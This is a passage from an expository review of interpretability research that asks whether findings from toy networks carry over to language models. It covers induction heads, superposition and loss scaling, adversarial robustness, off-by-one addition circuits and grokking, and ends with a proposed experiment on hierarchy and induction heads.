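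Rohweder and colleagues checked the two assumptions about the network in their toy models. The assumption about gradients requires the cosine to be small for every pair of heads, so the relevant figure is the largest absolute cosine among the 1,128 pairs that 48 heads form. They reported the smallest. By their measure the largest is always 1, because heads in the same layer add their outputs to the same vector and so have identical gradients. The levelling-off did occur on average, but it was stronger in the flat networks, which showed no self-repair.

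### From grammars to a language model

The second experiment compares models trained on synthetic text with one trained on natural text. Rohweder and colleagues trained two 17-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens each. One was trained on N-gram text, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it. The other was trained on text from a grammar that builds documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences, with different common words in each document. The natural-text model was OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

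The N-gram model developed none of the three phenomena. In the grammar model, induction-head attention rose sharply at around 6,000 steps and followed a course similar to OLMo-1B's, and the effect of function vectors grew from about the same point. Self-repair was stronger than in OLMo-1B, and in both models it ended up mainly in the middle layers. The grammar model had also learned the hierarchy itself, since a linear map could recover about 90% of the links in a sentence's parse tree from its middle-layer activations. Function vectors were not measured in OLMo-1B, to save computation, so the comparison with natural text covers only induction heads and self-repair.

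The two synthetic corpora differ in more than hierarchy. In the N-gram text, the vocabulary has the same probability ranking in every context, and only the steepness of the distribution varies. The most likely next token is therefore always the same, and it has a probability of 61% when the exponent is 2. A model trained on such text gains little from looking back for tokens to copy. The grammar, by contrast, makes certain words common within a document and rare elsewhere, which is another case of burstiness. The experiment on natural text shows that OLMo-1B has two of the same structures, but it cannot show that hierarchy caused them, because nobody trained a comparable model on natural text without hierarchy.

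### Induction heads and the statistics of text

For induction heads, the evidence about structure is better than the evidence about cause. Barez and colleagues describe models trained on natural text in which induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models suddenly became better at using long contexts, as measured by the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. (The grammar model's rise came after about 3.1 billion tokens, judging by its batch size and context length. The models differ so much that this agreement is probably a coincidence.)

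To test whether induction heads cause the improvement or merely appear at the same time, the original researchers changed the attention layer so that each position automatically received information about the previous token. This change lets an induction head form in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is strong evidence that induction heads produce the improvement in models trained on natural text. But the experiment did not vary the text, so it does not show which statistics of the text lead to induction heads.

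Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, start from the text instead. They study a transformer that has attention layers but no other hidden layers, and they prove approximate formulas for its weights early in training. The formulas depend on counts that one can make in any corpus. For the output weights, the relevant count is how often token j follows token i:

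Bᵢⱼ = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A second matrix, Φ, records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the context of a given token. The value weights, which determine what attention passes on, depend on the product of Φ and B. The weights that determine where the model attends depend on a longer combination of the two.

These weights grow at very different rates. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The output weights grow in proportion to t. The value weights get a gradient only from output weights that have already grown, so they grow as the integral of t, or t²/2. The gradient for the attention weights depends on both the output and value weights, so they grow as the integral of t · t²/2, or t⁴/8. For three layers and a context of 512 tokens, the theorem covers training up to t ≈ 0.028. By then the factors are about 0.028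 for the output weights, 0.0004 for the value weights and 0.00000007 for the attention weights. Reddy's small model learned in a similar order, with the readout first and attention later.

Im and colleagues report that the weights of an attention-only transformer trained on natural text closely match the formulas, even after the early stage. For the attention weights, this agreement matters more than the theorem, whose error bound at t ≈ 0.028 is about 1,500 times the factor above. Their result comes closer than the hierarchy experiment to identifying a cause in natural text, because it derives the weights from properties of the corpus. It explains associations such as the one between "bird" and "flew", but it does not predict when an induction head will form.

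### How loss falls with width

Some toy results give numerical predictions, which are easier to test. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* studies why language model loss falls as a power of model size. It uses the ReLU output model with firing probabilities pᵢ proportional to i^(−α), and varies the hidden width m.

If the network gives the m most common features a dimension each and drops the rest, the loss comes from the dropped features:

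L = (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value. For α above 1 and a very large number of features, this sum is proportional to m^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would therefore reduce the loss by only 13%.

If a network of width m represents every feature, its loss comes from interference and falls as 1/m, as in Guo, Liu and Gore's wide networks. At most about m²/2 columns can keep all their squared overlaps near 1/m. The remaining features could add a loss proportional to m^(−2(α−1)). In the trained toy networks, the loss fell with width as a power law whose exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the exponent stayed near 1 for α up to about 1.5.

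The paper presents this rule as an observation, and the derivation does not fully explain it. The sum of two power laws eventually falls at the rate of the slower one, which would make the exponent the smaller of the two numbers. The problem may not arise for language models, because m²/2 exceeds the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A width of 768 leaves room for about 295,000 columns, several times a vocabulary of 50,000.

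To test the prediction, the paper treats each token as a feature and examines four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so if the models simply dropped rare tokens, loss would hardly improve with width and the exponent would be near zero. Instead, after allowing for the part of the loss that width does not affect, the paper finds that loss falls as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. It also infers an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results. Both exponents are slightly below 1 but far from zero.

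This is a good quantitative match in behaviour, but the evidence about structure is weaker. In the language models' output matrices, the mean squared overlap between token vectors is roughly 1/m, as predicted, but random vectors have the same average overlap. As for cause, the experiments varied superposition only in the toy network, using weight decay or its opposite, a term that pushes columns towards length 1. Language models reach strong superposition without any such push, for reasons the paper leaves open. Larger language models also usually have more layers as well as more width, and the toy network has no counterpart to those layers. The claim would be much stronger if someone trained language models with different degrees of superposition and the exponent changed as predicted.

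### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be partly responsible, because an attacker can move one feature's output by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it. If the change to the input has length ε, the output for feature i can move before the ReLU by up to

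ε √(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²)

For a column of length 1 with no overlaps, this is ε. If 100 columns of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the sum is 100/20 = 5, so the same attack can move the output √5 ≈ 2.2 times as far.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes toy networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They trained 30 networks with feature firing probabilities from 1 down to 0.1 and attacked each with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs.

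Changing the firing probability also changes the inputs being attacked, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. Gorton and Lewis therefore also intervened in the other direction, training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs (adversarial training). At the same firing probability, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. However, robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, perhaps because it also matters which features overlap.

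In the toy networks, superposition and robustness affect each other. In a larger model, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training for robustness changes superposition, since they had no way to adjust superposition there. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they trained SAEs on the classifiers' activations and treated lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust classifiers' activations better. A strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a simpler attack raised it only to 128.

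Reconstruction error is a doubtful proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything other than less superposition that would lower it, but the SynthSAEBench experiments suggest that stronger correlations between features can. These correlations improved reconstruction for nearly every type of SAE, even though the overlap between feature directions stayed the same. Matching Pursuit SAEs even reconstructed the activations better when there was more overlap. Adversarial training might also make a classifier drop cues that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Its activations would then contain fewer features and be easier for SAEs to reconstruct. The classifier would have less superposition, but its earlier vulnerability might have come from those cues rather than from interference.

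### Addition in toy networks and language models

Modular addition is one of the best understood toy tasks. When the answers wrap around at 113, a network can represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w that fit a whole number of waves into 113 steps. It can then add two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies, which is highest for the correct answer. One frequency alone separates the answers poorly, because the closest wrong one scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. Several frequencies together widen the gap.

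Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) note in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* that language models also often represent numbers by waves. This similarity does not show that a language model adds by the same steps as a toy network, or that it has waves for the same reason. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so a wave that repeats every ten numbers is enough to find the last digit, but a model also needs some way to represent how large the sum is.

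Ye and colleagues study a different task, off-by-one addition. The prompt contains examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to infer that 3 + 3 should give 7. All six language models they tried could do this to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost always right with eight examples.

Ye and colleagues traced the extra +1 in off-by-one addition to a circuit in Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, that resembles an induction head. One group of heads attends from each example's answer to the equals sign before it and seems to register that the answer was unexpected. At the final equals sign, a second group attends to those earlier answers and adds 1 to the result. When they disabled six heads in the second group, off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads had little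 effect. Three other language models had similar circuits, and the same heads in Gemma-2 helped it shift letters in a simple cipher.

Toy networks did not learn the task, even with direct training on it. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on sums of numbers up to 99, with five examples in each prompt:

| Training data | Standard addition | Off by one | Off by two |
|---|---|---|---|
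| Standard only | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Half standard, half off by one | 53.7% | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| Half standard, half off by two | 16.0% | 75.7% | 10.6% |

In the second row, the network learned both answers but could not use the prompt to select the right one. More layers and different mixtures did not help. The result in the third row is stranger because the network usually gave the off-by-one answer, which was never correct in training.

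Waves could explain this, although Ye and colleagues did not look for them in the toy networks. Suppose that a network scores answers with a wave of frequency w and can't tell whether the answer should be s or s + 2. If it adds the scores for both, answer c gets

cos(w(s − c)) + cos(w(s + 2 − c)) = 2 cos(w) cos(w(s + 1 − c))

The score is 2 cos(w) for s + 1 and 2 cos²(w) for s and s + 2. If the wave repeats over more than four numbers, cos(w) lies between 0 and 1, so the middle number scores highest. When the two possible answers are s and s + 1, no whole number lies between them and they tie, which fits the roughly even split in the second row.

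Here the language models have a mechanism that researchers have tried and failed to produce in a toy network. Nobody knows what the toy data lacks, so the cause in natural text is also unknown. Ye and colleagues suggest testing whether exposure to related material, such as puzzles, helps the circuit form. They also cite an earlier study in which small transformers formed a two-head circuit with similar attention patterns when trained on other tasks that copying alone could not solve. The failure may therefore be due to this particular task or training procedure, not to small networks in general.

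### Grokking and pretraining

A network groks when it fits its training data early but begins to generalise only after much more training. In modular addition, the network first memorises the training sums. The wave-based circuit develops gradually while accuracy on new sums is still poor, and accuracy jumps once this circuit takes over and the memorising parts disappear. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which the memorising and wave-based circuits compete, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted new effects, including networks that lose their ability to generalise.

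But their review also concludes that studies have not shown grokking's quantitative results to carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. It points to differences in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. The number of passes seems especially important. There are only 12,769 sums modulo 113, and a toy network trains on a fixed subset of them thousands of times, while a language model usually trains on most of its text once or a few times. If it trains on each passage only once, the loss on a training batch is also a loss on new text, so the long gap between fitting the data and generalising cannot appear. The gap could still appear for passages or facts that the training data repeat often.

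Some qualitative findings have counterparts in language models. Barez and colleagues cite a model trained to fill in missing words, whose attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before its score on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement, which is evidence that the pattern contributed to it. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then improved quickly. In both cases an internal change came before a change in behaviour, as in grokking. But neither result shows that a formula for how long a toy network takes to grok would predict anything about pretraining. Researchers also identified nearly all such early signs in hindsight, after the model had been trained.

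### What the successes have in common

The results that carry over best are those that researchers can measure the same way in toy networks and in models trained on natural data. The test for induction heads uses random tokens and attention weights, so it works in any transformer. Measuring the scaling exponent requires only model widths and losses. Superposition is easy to measure in a toy network, where the features are known, but measuring it in ResNet18 required a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and an assumption about what the SAE's error means.

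A toy result is also more likely to carry over to models trained on natural data if it depends little on the toy settings. When every feature is represented, the loss falls as 1/m for many frequency distributions. But when the network drops rare features, the exponent depends directly on α, so predicting the loss of a language model would require an accurate value of α for its real features. The time a network takes to grok depends on weight decay, initial weights and the amount of data, so a time measured in a toy network is unlikely to carry over. The finding that an internal change can come before a change in behaviour seems to depend on far fewer settings.

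A toy mechanism must also be useful on natural data to appear in models trained on it. Text repeats names and phrases, so copying is useful, and induction heads, which do this copying, appear in many models. But knowing what is useful is not enough to build the right toy dataset, as the failure on off-by-one addition shows. These patterns come from a few cases, most of which researchers chose because they expected a connection between the toy and natural settings, so further cases could easily change the patterns.

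### A test that could fail

Researchers could test the claim that hierarchy causes induction heads in language models by making two altered versions of a natural corpus, one with hierarchy but little exact repetition and the other with repetition but no hierarchy.

For the first, they would keep each name or content word where it first appears in a document and replace later occurrences with different words that suit the topic and grammar. For the second, they would generate N-gram text from the real corpus's short-range statistics and copy some stretches within each document. The copying should match the original text in how often the first token of a pair recurs and how reliably the same token follows it, two quantities that *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* separates. The researchers would have to agree beforehand that the copied text is not hierarchical,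 because each copied stretch amounts to one hidden variable and the hierarchy theorems require two levels. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could later call the text hierarchical.

Induction heads should form only on the first corpus if hierarchy is the cause, and only on the second if repetition is. Heads on both corpora would mean that hierarchy is not necessary, and heads on neither would mean that it is not enough by itself. The researchers should decide in advance what score counts as an induction head, use several random seeds, and train long enough to distinguish a late induction head from a missing one. They should also check that disabling the heads they find makes the model worse at copying.

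Such a test would take little compute. Rohweder and colleagues needed about a day on four H100 processors to train their synthetic-text models. The test would require one more corpus as a control, because replacing words also makes text less natural. This corpus would have the same number of replacements, but only of words that occur once in their document, so that the repetitions stay in place.
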